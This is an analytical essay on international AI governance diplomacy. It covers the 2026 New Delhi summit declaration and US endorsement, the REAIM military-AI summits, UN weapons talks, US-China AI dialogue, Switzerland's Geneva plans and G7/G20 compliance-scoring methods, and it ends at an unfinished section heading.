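The revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, a Council of the European Union document, already uses the name "Trusted AI Commons", so negotiators had dropped "Safety" by then. The draft doesn't mention inclusivity either.

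India made only small corrections to the body of the text afterwards:

- "In complimentarily with" became "In complementarity with".
- "We will work to fostering" became "we will work to foster".
- "Centered" became "centred", and one sentence gained a comma.
- The space for the number of countries disappeared from the opening, and the endorsers' names replaced the placeholders.

Every pillar, project and commitment stayed the same. The version in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, still has both grammatical mistakes, which suggests that nobody was rewriting the text by then. Any important concession to the United States must therefore have come before 10 February.

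In the last days, the talks were about which governments would sign. On 20 February the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that India was trying to "maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He postponed publication until the next day and declined to describe the contents. In ThePrint's *70 nations on board for Delhi declaration, more expected* (2026), he said that discussions with many other governments were continuing. India was therefore still negotiating privately, but it was asking governments to accept a text whose wording it had already settled.

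### Why the totals differ

Reports of how many governments endorsed the declaration differ because they date from different days and do not all count organisations.

| When | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February, before publication | 70–75 | Not specified | Not final |
| 21 February, on publication | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| After Bangladesh joined | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| 24 February, after Costa Rica and Guatemala also joined | 89 | 2 | 91 |

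The figure of 75 comes from Nair's *India AI Summit* (2026), which described at least that many countries as ready to sign. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the breakdown on publication day, while The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* mentions only the 86 countries. DGA Group's total of 89 fits the list after Bangladesh joined.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists "89 countries and the EU" as endorsing the declaration, but omits the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects. Brookings wrote that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations". This wording implies a total of 92, but the 91 already include the United States.

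India added late endorsers to the list without reopening the text, and its technology ministry announced the new total, as IANS reported. The copy that India's embassy in Belgrade published lists Bangladesh in alphabetical order, with no note about its late endorsement like the one about New Zealand under the Bletchley Declaration. The Indian list alone therefore does not show which governments had agreed by the time of the summit.

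### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Calls for more coordination in "international governance" and supports a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Does not use the word; mentions "international cooperation" and "appropriate policy frameworks" |
| Inclusion | Calls for "inclusive" AI and mentions gender equality and linguistic diversity | Does not use "inclusive" or "inclusivity"; refers to affordable access for "all countries" and benefits for "all sections of society" |
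| Sustainability | Calls for AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use | Does not use "sustainable"; supports "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Safety | Praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promises to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Does not use "safety" or "risk"; calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| National sovereignty | States that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies" | Mentions respect for "national sovereignty" and "national laws" |
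| "Voluntary" | Once, about pledges from earlier summits | Ten times |
| "Non-binding" | Never | Three times |

India kept many of the Paris text's subjects but described them differently, replacing inclusion with access and sustainability with efficiency. A minister could present energy efficiency as good for the climate or simply as a way to cut costs. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar shift in the summits' language, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

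The change on safety was larger. The New Delhi declaration says only that deepening governments' understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the declaration names none of them.

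The New Delhi declaration also dropped the Paris statement's references to the UN. The Paris statement placed itself among named international agreements and institutions, while the New Delhi declaration refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming any. This allowed endorsers to describe the declaration in very different ways. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) connected the EU's endorsement with a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The United States endorsed the same text while rejecting global governance altogether.

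The declaration's verbs also limited its demands. The 10 February draft uses "take note" and "we recognize" six times each, and begins one sentence with "Recognizing". It uses "we will" only once, to promise work on a "shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. These counts are the same in the final text. The declaration attaches the following documents and projects to its seven pillars.

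| Pillar | Document or project | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Recognize |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
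| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices, which has no name in the text | Take note |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling, and a playbook on developing an AI workforce | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient Artificial Intelligence | Recognize |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure | Take note |

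The New Delhi text calls most of its initiatives voluntary and describes the infrastructure playbook as a "reference resource". The Paris statement was not much more demanding, but it reported that "founding members" had launched a public-interest AI platform, and it reaffirmed a commitment to the UN dialogue. A government could more easily object to those passages than to voluntary initiatives.

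### Did the wording persuade Washington?

Softer wording is an explanation that fits the evidence well. India left out or replaced all the language that the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the American delegation called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and criticised the UN's Global Dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The Paris statement had supported that dialogue, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention the dialogue, climate or equity.

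However, vague wording was not enough to win American support for the Paris statement. CSIS noted that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangerous technologies, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague. A host that wants American endorsement may therefore achieve more by removing a few objectionable references than by weakening every promise.

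The wording also cannot explain why the United States wanted to endorse any text. Kratsios told other governments that putting their people first did not mean joining efforts that were "purely symbolic". A declaration that mostly takes note of voluntary documents could easily fit that description. The United States probably had some other reason to support India's text, or at least saw little harm in doing so.

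Better preparation is a less convincing explanation, at least if it means more consultation. France had spent months on its governance group, and European governments had discussed at least three drafts. Both hosts also had a nearly final text about a week before the leaders met. India's main advantage was knowing which American government it was dealing with. By February 2026, Vance had explained his objections in Paris and the administration had published an AI strategy, so India could have learned much of what Washington would refuse without any private meetings.

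France had no such opportunity. It would have had to rewrite a nearly finished statement for an administration that was still filling its posts, and persuade dozens of other governments to accept the changes. A longer delay might have helped, but France might also have lost endorsements from governments that wanted the original language.

### The relationship with India

Refusing the host's main text on 21 February would have been awkward for the United States. Its relations with India had recently improved after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and supply-chain security. The two governments also issued a joint declaration that day in favour of an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation",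 as eNCA reported.

The United States also had commercial reasons to please India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists senior State and Commerce department officials in the delegation. Kratsios announced programmes to help other countries finance and use American AI systems, and he wanted their pursuit of AI sovereignty to become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". The previous year, Vance had gone to Paris to criticise European rules while the United States and Europe were also arguing over tariffs.

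Still, governments friendly with Washington did not always make the same choice it did. Qatar belonged to Pax Silica but is missing from the declaration's list. The United States may also not need a friendly host to endorse a text. In November 2026 it accepted APEC's broadly worded technology statement, which China had overseen as host. That comparison is imperfect, because a refusal would have blocked APEC's text for everyone and because Trump and Xi were trying to improve relations at the time.

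It is unclear whether the Americans agreed to the New Delhi text before or after they settled their bilateral agreements with India. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that India traded one for the other. Officials may have prepared all three texts for the same visit because that was convenient.

### A policy that allows voluntary cooperation

Kratsios's speech in New Delhi gives some support to the Brookings reading that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation. He opposed global governance but said that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust. He wanted governments to write domestic rules for particular sectors and uses of AI, which India's declaration does not prevent.

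But the Paris statement was voluntary too, so this policy explains the two decisions only if the wording also mattered. American officials may have seen the Paris text as support for a larger UN role. India's repeated use of "voluntary" made no legal difference, but it gave them an easy answer to anyone who accused them of accepting global governance.

Other texts suggest that the administration was willing to endorse joint declarations when they supported its own policy. In late 2025 in Gyeongju, it accepted APEC's AI initiative, which members could carry out in their own ways. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg introduced a US-backed Declaration on AI Opportunity in June 2026 while again rejecting a global governance framework.

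The most likely explanation is that American policy changed little between the two summits, and India wrote a declaration that fitted it. Better relations then gave Washington a reason to endorse it. The draft barely changed, which is consistent with there having been no major concession in the final week.

The wording became softer, relations with the host improved and the administration had more time. Because these changes coincided, two cases cannot show how much each one contributed. We cannot know whether the United States would have decided differently if the two summits had swapped texts. The comparison can only rule out simpler claims, such as that the Trump administration rejects every multilateral text on AI or refuses to endorse anything that China has endorsed.

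American comments on the earlier drafts would provide better evidence. The Geneva summit may also provide some, because Switzerland wants to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. If the United States endorsed a Geneva text with strong passages on both, wording would seem less important to its earlier decisions. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since relations with Switzerland might be the cause.

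### Was the New Delhi text too general?

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that the wide endorsement, especially from the United States, showed that the declaration's agenda had the industry's approval and did not meaningfully protect the public. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* (2026) supported the declaration's aims on open-source AI and shared digital resources but found no concrete commitments to either.

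Kak is right that the declaration offers the public little protection, because it does not require governments to regulate companies, test models or report accidents. Her inference from the American endorsement is weaker. The endorsement shows that Washington found nothing unacceptable in the text, but governments with much stricter rules, including the EU, endorsed it too. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" would suit many companies, but that does not prove they wrote or requested it.

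India defended the declaration mainly by pointing to its broad support. In The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Vaishnaw said the principle of making AI resources available to everyone "has been accepted by all". His government also contrasted the result with earlier summits, including Paris, that had failed to reach consensus. DGA Group considered the endorsement significant because the United States and Britain had not endorsed the Paris text a year earlier.

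Getting the United States, China and the EU to accept the same principle has some value. A poorer country can quote it when asking for cheaper access to computing power, and the attached projects may give officials something practical to work on. But the governments agreed to "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable, which they can do without spending anything. They did not agree on how much access to provide, who would pay for it or when it would begin.

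## What do hosts do when the main powers will not agree on one text?

India got both the United States and China to endorse a text that required very little. In a separate series of summits on military AI, the hosts moved towards more detailed texts, and by the third summit neither country would endorse the text. A host that cannot get the main powers to agree can take the subject to the United Nations, work with a smaller group, leave the rivals to deal with each other, or organise a summit around joint projects. Governments tried or planned all four in 2026.

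### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea held the second in Seoul, and Spain held the third in A Coruña. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
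| Attendance | About 2,000 people from 100 countries | 1,952 people from 96 countries | 85 states |
| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The attendance figures come from the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*, Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) and a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). For The Hague, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 endorsing states, while South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60. The Seoul figure comes from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible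 AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

More states endorsed the A Coruña declaration after the summit ended. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45 states, 31 of which belong to the Council of Europe. The number of endorsing states was 43% lower than at Seoul on closing day, or 26% lower with the later endorsers included.

The text from The Hague was easy to accept. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a Call to Action that stressed the "paramount importance" of responsible use and mentioned worries such as unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation. Human rights experts complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones. The United States and China both endorsed it, but the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the summit, and China recommended working through the UN.

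In Seoul, officials wanted a more "action-oriented" text, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. China did not endorse the resulting Blueprint, apparently because one of its 20 points called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this passage was the main reason for China's objection. The United States and Britain, which also have nuclear weapons, accepted it.

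Spain's text had no nuclear clause but went further than Seoul's on what armed forces should do day to day. This comparison uses The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) for Seoul and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action* for A Coruña.

| Subject | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Encourage the development of effective procedures | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, in line with existing obligations |
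| Testing | Discuss "rigorous" testing protocols further | Build testing requirements into policies, doctrine and procurement |
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Keep audit trails, encourage clear chains of command and consider procedures for investigations |
| National organisation | Stress the importance of strategies and policies | Encourage each state to name a coordinating official |
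| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control | No mention |

### Did the detail drive governments away?

More concrete policies probably drove some governments away. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing them. A promise to keep an audit trail, for example, creates work for a defence ministry, and critics can ask to see the records.

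But the Seoul text was also more detailed than the one from The Hague, and it won about as many endorsements. Other things had changed by 2026. Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. It also suggests that the series lost momentum when Spain's summit slipped from late 2025 into 2026.

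The American refusal reflected the Trump administration's wider position on military AI and had little to do with audit trails. In October 2025 the administration had voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported the previous one. In January 2026 the Pentagon called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" in a new strategy. The Spanish text mentioned the UN resolution among recent developments, so the administration would have had trouble endorsing even a vaguer version of the text. Sixteen days after the summit closed, the United States and China were both listed under the New Delhi declaration, which covered neither the UN's work nor military AI.

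China's behaviour is harder to explain. If the nuclear clause had been its only objection, it could have come back once Spain left the clause out. Perhaps it had other objections by then, or saw little point in accepting limits that the United States had rejected.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma". Every state might be safer if all of them restricted military AI, but a state that restricts itself alone may fall behind its adversaries. An endorsement from a country with a small army does little to ease that fear. When a major power stays away, the host of a military summit therefore loses more than a host whose text is about sharing training courses.

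Even the more specific text left out the most demanding proposals. The Dutch government set up a Global Commission on military AI in 2023, and the commission's 2025 report made five core recommendations. RSIS found only two in the Spanish text: following law and ethics, and keeping humans responsible. The missing three were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The summit ended without naming a next host, and RSIS suggests that any fourth meeting should focus on practical safeguards instead of another document.

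### Taking the subject to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Spain wanted the conclusions from A Coruña to enter UN debates too, according to Revista Española de Defensa (2026). Every member has a vote in the General Assembly, and no single government can block a resolution. The United States warned in 2025 that the process could lead to "a global governance regime", but the 2025 resolution passed and called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

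Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, have been much slower. The expert group leading the talks works by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write the rules, but the governments did not decide whether they would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

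Leaving the legal status open lets everyone begin work on the substance, such as which targets a machine may attack. It also makes the drafting harder to judge, because a government might accept a strict sentence if it expects a political declaration but oppose the same sentence if it expects a treaty. The dispute over legal status may return in 2028, after the draft is finished.

Campaigners can also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly. Just Security predicted before the A Coruña summit that there would be loud calls to do so if the expert group got less than a full mandate to negotiate a treaty. This route could produce a treaty sooner, since no consensus rule would apply, but probably without the states that make the most advanced weapons.

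### Smaller groups of aligned states

A government can also choose partners that already agree with it. The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 as a group for securing supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. At its second summit, in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI. Tanner and colleagues describe the statement as favouring a "pro-growth approach".

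Pax Silica has fewer members than the statement has supporters. Ten partners joined at the June summit, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the group to 24 signatories. More than a dozen affiliated countries also took part. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement, presumably so that other members could avoid addressing its status. The host of a global summit can rarely decide so freely who joins and on what terms.

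The United States also offered funding for the group's work. On 1 July, less than a week after the summit, the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money will help build a platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama, one of the ten new partners. None of this restricts AI developers, but it gives members something they can use.

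China's equivalent is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that no major Western democracy is among them. Beijing presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. It is meant to be permanent, so it could keep working between annual meetings, while the AI summit series has no staff to do so. It is too new to judge how much its members will share.

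Each group has a leader that can choose the subject and fund work on it, but the group may also depend on that leader's politics. A host that relies on one powerful sponsor likewise risks losing support when the sponsor's politics change. After the United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, the supporting states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the work stopped when the American administration changed in 2025.

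The two groups have not yet split countries into separate camps. Members of both appear on the list for the A Coruña text, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. The list includes Chile, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Panama, which all joined Pax Silica in June, and Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese organization.

Signs of rivalry remain. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as criticism of American limits on chip exports, or of safety rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. If one group comes to treat safety rules as a way to keep technology from the other, a later host will find it much harder to write a sentence on safety that both accept.

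### A direct deal between rivals

The United States and China have also negotiated with each other. In the week of the leaders' summit in Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so the ministry's description suggests that little from those talks had lasted.

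In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI should always remain under human control.

Two days after that, the Chinese and US governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The public part of the process had taken about a week. The Chinese statement was only a page long and gave few details.

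In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue planned for that month or whether the incident channel has opened.

Governments sometimes make a promise in a direct deal that they refuse to make at a summit. In November 2024, two months after China rejected the Seoul text, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul clause also covered actions that inform such a decision, which could include early-warning systems, so the narrower wording in Lima may have mattered as much as the setting. China may also have preferred to exchange this assurance with its main nuclear rival rather than endorse a text that two American allies had drafted.

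A bilateral channel has another advantage for Trump, who can accept it without supporting a global institution. The disadvantage for everyone else is that two governments decide what to report and whom to tell. If an incident in either country affected a hospital in Kenya, the September agreement, as announced, would give the Kenyan government no right to be told. The channel also depends on relations between the two governments, which can worsen over issues unrelated to AI, such as tariffs or Taiwan.

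### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

The Swiss hosts of the next AI summit seem to be giving less weight to a common text, though they have not always described their aims in the same way. In February 2026 President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that the summit would focus on international law and building commonly accepted global rules. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, he also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

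A day later, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider sounded more modest. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) described the Swiss as "only" facilitators who would first look for areas where governments shared a vision and wanted to make progress. He compared AI with engines, which are governed by thousands of technical, legal and social norms rather than by a single institution. Schneider had chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, so he knew how much work a common legal text takes.

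By August the Swiss government said it aimed to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that would last beyond the summit (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The announcement mentions neither international law nor common rules, and its two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", would fit almost any government's policy. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that officials kept the framework open to accommodate new developments.

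As of August, Switzerland had not announced whether it would seek a declaration, but there are small signs that it may. The August statement includes a promise that sponsors will not influence the summit's "political outcomes". In a consultation that spring, Schneider asked which tools Swiss researchers and companies could develop "in addition to producing a political outcome". Such an outcome could be a full declaration, or only a short summary by the chair that no other government has to endorse.

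GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports on a consultation that drew on a round table of 42 people in Zurich and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They asked for audit templates, shared formats for reporting incidents, training materials and open AI models in many languages. They also wanted Switzerland to set up, before the summit begins, a way of following up on its results. Most of the people at the round table came from Swiss universities, companies and associations, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what foreign governments would accept.

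Suppose twelve governments agreed in Geneva to use the same form for reporting AI incidents. They could start at once, and others could join when ready. A government that disliked the form could stay out without undermining the summit, because no single list would show who had refused. India attached such projects to its declaration, but Switzerland could go further by making them the main result.

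This approach makes failure less visible, which helps the host but is not always good for others. With twenty separate projects, each government can join the two or three that suit it, and all of them can have something to announce. Projects that would constrain powerful companies or armies may attract only countries without them. Switzerland could reduce this risk by accepting only projects with a budget, a responsible organisation and a date for reporting results.

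### Broad meetings or small groups?

The table compares the options on the evidence so far, with "depth" again meaning how much change a commitment demands.

| Option | Membership | Depth | Speed | Risk of rival blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad declaration | Dozens of states, sometimes including both rivals | Usually low | About a year from planning to text | Low |
| UN negotiation | Open to most or all states | Potentially high, if it ends in a treaty | Often many years | Low |
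| Aligned group | 24 to 35 states in the 2026 examples | Money and joint projects are possible; limits on members are less likely | Months | High, if each rival leads its own group |
| Direct deal | Two states | Potentially high, but the 2026 terms are thin | Days or weeks, when leaders want it | Low between the two, though others may feel excluded |
| Partnerships | Different for each project | Depends on the project | Some can start before the summit | Moderate, if rivals sponsor competing projects |

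Supporters of broad meetings argue that AI will affect countries that have no chance of building advanced models. Those countries have little influence over a private deal between the United States and China, and in a group led by one power, they may have to accept that power's terms to get its chips or money. A broad meeting at least lets them object before others settle the rules. It also gives officials from rival states a reason to meet when relations are bad. A 2023 summit in The Hague brought American and Chinese officials together less than two weeks after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic.

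Broad agreement can also help an idea spread. If the United States, China and fifty other countries accept that humans remain responsible for AI weapons, a general in any of them will find it harder to argue the opposite. Just Security considers it much harder to spread ideas this way without a major military power strongly engaged in the REAIM process, but RSIS argues that middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the process, can keep it going.

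The argument for small groups is that a particular problem can be solved without most of the governments at a large summit. For example, an incident channel between the United States and China could address much of the danger from the largest AI supercomputers, and a dozen countries can share a training course without the agreement of the other 180. Small groups can also write more exact texts, because each extra member may bring another red line.

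Which argument is stronger depends on what happens if some countries stay out. Participants in the Swiss consultation said that coalitions of willing states can make progress on some subjects, but that military and security questions depend heavily on the major powers. A shared training course still works without China, for example, while a limit on autonomous weapons may not last if China, Russia and the United States all ignore it, because of the dilemma Brekelmans described.

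A host can combine the two by starting with a small group and widening it later. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal to the Security Council. He wanted countries to begin with limited agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later create a global alert system. Anthropic would have to follow such rules but might also benefit from them, since large firms can afford extensive testing more easily than small ones.

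Extending an agreement between a few governments to others works only if the newcomers can still change the text, which most governments at the Copenhagen climate conference had almost no chance to do. If the United States and China agree on what counts as an AI incident and then offer their definition to other governments in Geneva, those governments may well accept it, since a common definition is useful to them. They will be more likely to accept if Switzerland receives the definition months before June and lets them propose amendments.

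## How often are non-binding summit promises kept in other fields?

A detailed text is worth more than a vague one only if governments carry it out. The AI summits have a short record, but the G7 has issued non-binding promises since 1975. The G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, has issued them at leaders' summits since 2008. Researchers at the University of Toronto publish compliance rates for both groups, but these are easy to misread without knowing the calculation method.

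### How the Toronto groups score a promise

The university's G7 Research Group has published a report every year since 1996, and its G20 Research Group uses the same method. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Coders search the summit's texts for promises. A sentence counts if the leaders jointly undertake to do something in future and the action is precise enough to measure. "We will" and "we pledge" normally qualify, while "we welcome" and "we note" do not.
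2. The group picks a sample, because there are too many promises to check them all. It looks for important promises that cover the main subjects. It also considers whether governments could make progress within a year and whether there is enough public information.
3. For each promise, someone writes a rule on what would count as full, partial or no compliance.
4. Analysts look for what each member did before the next summit. They give +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or action in the opposite direction. If they find no evidence either way, the score is −1.
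5. They average the scores and convert the result with the formula: percentage = 50 × (score + 1).

Suppose four governments make the same promise. Two keep it and two only make a start, so their scores are +1, +1, 0 and 0. The average of +0.5 converts to 75%, although only half of the governments kept the promise. If all four had only made a start, the result would be 50%.

New laws, budgets, programmes and staff can all count towards compliance. So can a minister's speech reaffirming the promise, though the manual treats this as the weakest kind of action. The analysts score a government's actions, usually without waiting to see whether they solve the problem.

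### The long-run averages and the latest scores

| Promises | Number assessed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| G7, all subjects and years | A sample from most summits | 78% |
| G7, Kananaskis summit, 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% |
| G20, all subjects, 2008–2024 | 447 | 71% |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro summit, 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% |
| G7, AI only, 2018–2024 | 4 of 57 | 92% |
| G20, digital subjects only | 19 | 75% |

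John Kirton, who directs the G20 group, gives average compliance over the long run and by subject for the G7 in *G7 AI Governance* (2025) and for the G20 in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026).

The individual scores are more informative than the averages. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists 160 scores, one for each of eight members on each of 20 promises. Of these, 106 are full compliance, 45 are partial and nine are failures. Members therefore fully complied in about two-thirds of cases, although the average score is 80%. The scores in the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) show full compliance in 135 of 272 cases, or just under half.

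Scores also vary widely among members. The EU and Brazil, the host, each scored 92% on the Rio promises, while the United States scored 27%. President Biden agreed to the Rio text in November 2024, two months before he left office. The assessment ran until November 2025, so most of the American score reflects how the Trump administration handled promises made under Biden. The United States scored 73% on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump himself accepted.

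The AI average of 92% covers only four promises, though Kirton concludes from it that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. In 2018 the leaders promised to promote retraining for workers who needed new skills, which scored 75%. In 2019 they promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" by sharing research, which scored 100%. In 2021 they promised to aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI, which scored 94%. A fourth promise, from 2023, scored 100%. The 2019 and 2021 promises would have been hard to break without giving up on AI altogether.

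At Kananaskis, leaders also promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small companies adopt AI, and to use AI to improve energy systems and supply chains. Both promises scored 88%. The G20's latest digital score was 79%, for a Rio promise to work with online platforms on transparency and responsibility. None of these promises required a government to restrict what an AI developer could release, so the scores are little guide to whether governments would keep one that did.

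### Why an older study found only a third

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels reached a much less favorable result in *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975-1989* (1992). They identified 209 measurable promises in the declarations of the first fifteen economic summits and scored each on a continuous scale from −1 to +1, where −1 meant that a government had achieved the opposite of what it promised. The average was 0.317, which they took to mean that governments had delivered about a third of what they promised.

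The older study's 32% is the better figure to compare with Toronto's 78%. Applying the Toronto formula to the older study's score of 0.317 would give 66%, but this would be misleading because a zero in the older study appears to mean that a government delivered nothing, while a zero in Toronto's scoring means that it did part of what it promised.

One reason for the difference is that von Furstenberg and Daniels focused on outcomes. If a government promised to reduce inflation, they checked whether inflation fell. A Toronto analyst could give full marks for a serious anti-inflation budget even if rising oil prices then cancelled its effect. Von Furstenberg and Daniels also scored every promise they could measure, rather than a sample chosen partly for how easy it was to assess.

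Compliance scores also depend on the period studied. Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *G7/8 Commitments and Compliance*, list Toronto-style scores for nine of the summits between 1975 and 1989. Their weighted average is about −0.15, or 43%, though they cover only 17 promises. This is much closer to the older study's result than to today's averages. The economic subject matter is a less likely explanation for the low early scores, since *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the 2026 summit in Évian, reports 85% compliance for 34 more recent promises on macroeconomic policy.

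Governments may have become better at keeping their promises. Kokotsis, a political scientist who has worked on the Toronto scores, found that compliance rose substantially in the later summits she studied and attributed much of the rise to national and international institutions. The summits of the 1970s had few ministerial meetings or working groups to support them. But leaders may also have begun making easier promises. The Global Governance Program classes 93% of the promises from the first summit as ambitious, compared with 51% in 1996 and 60% of the sample from 2025.

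### What seems to raise compliance

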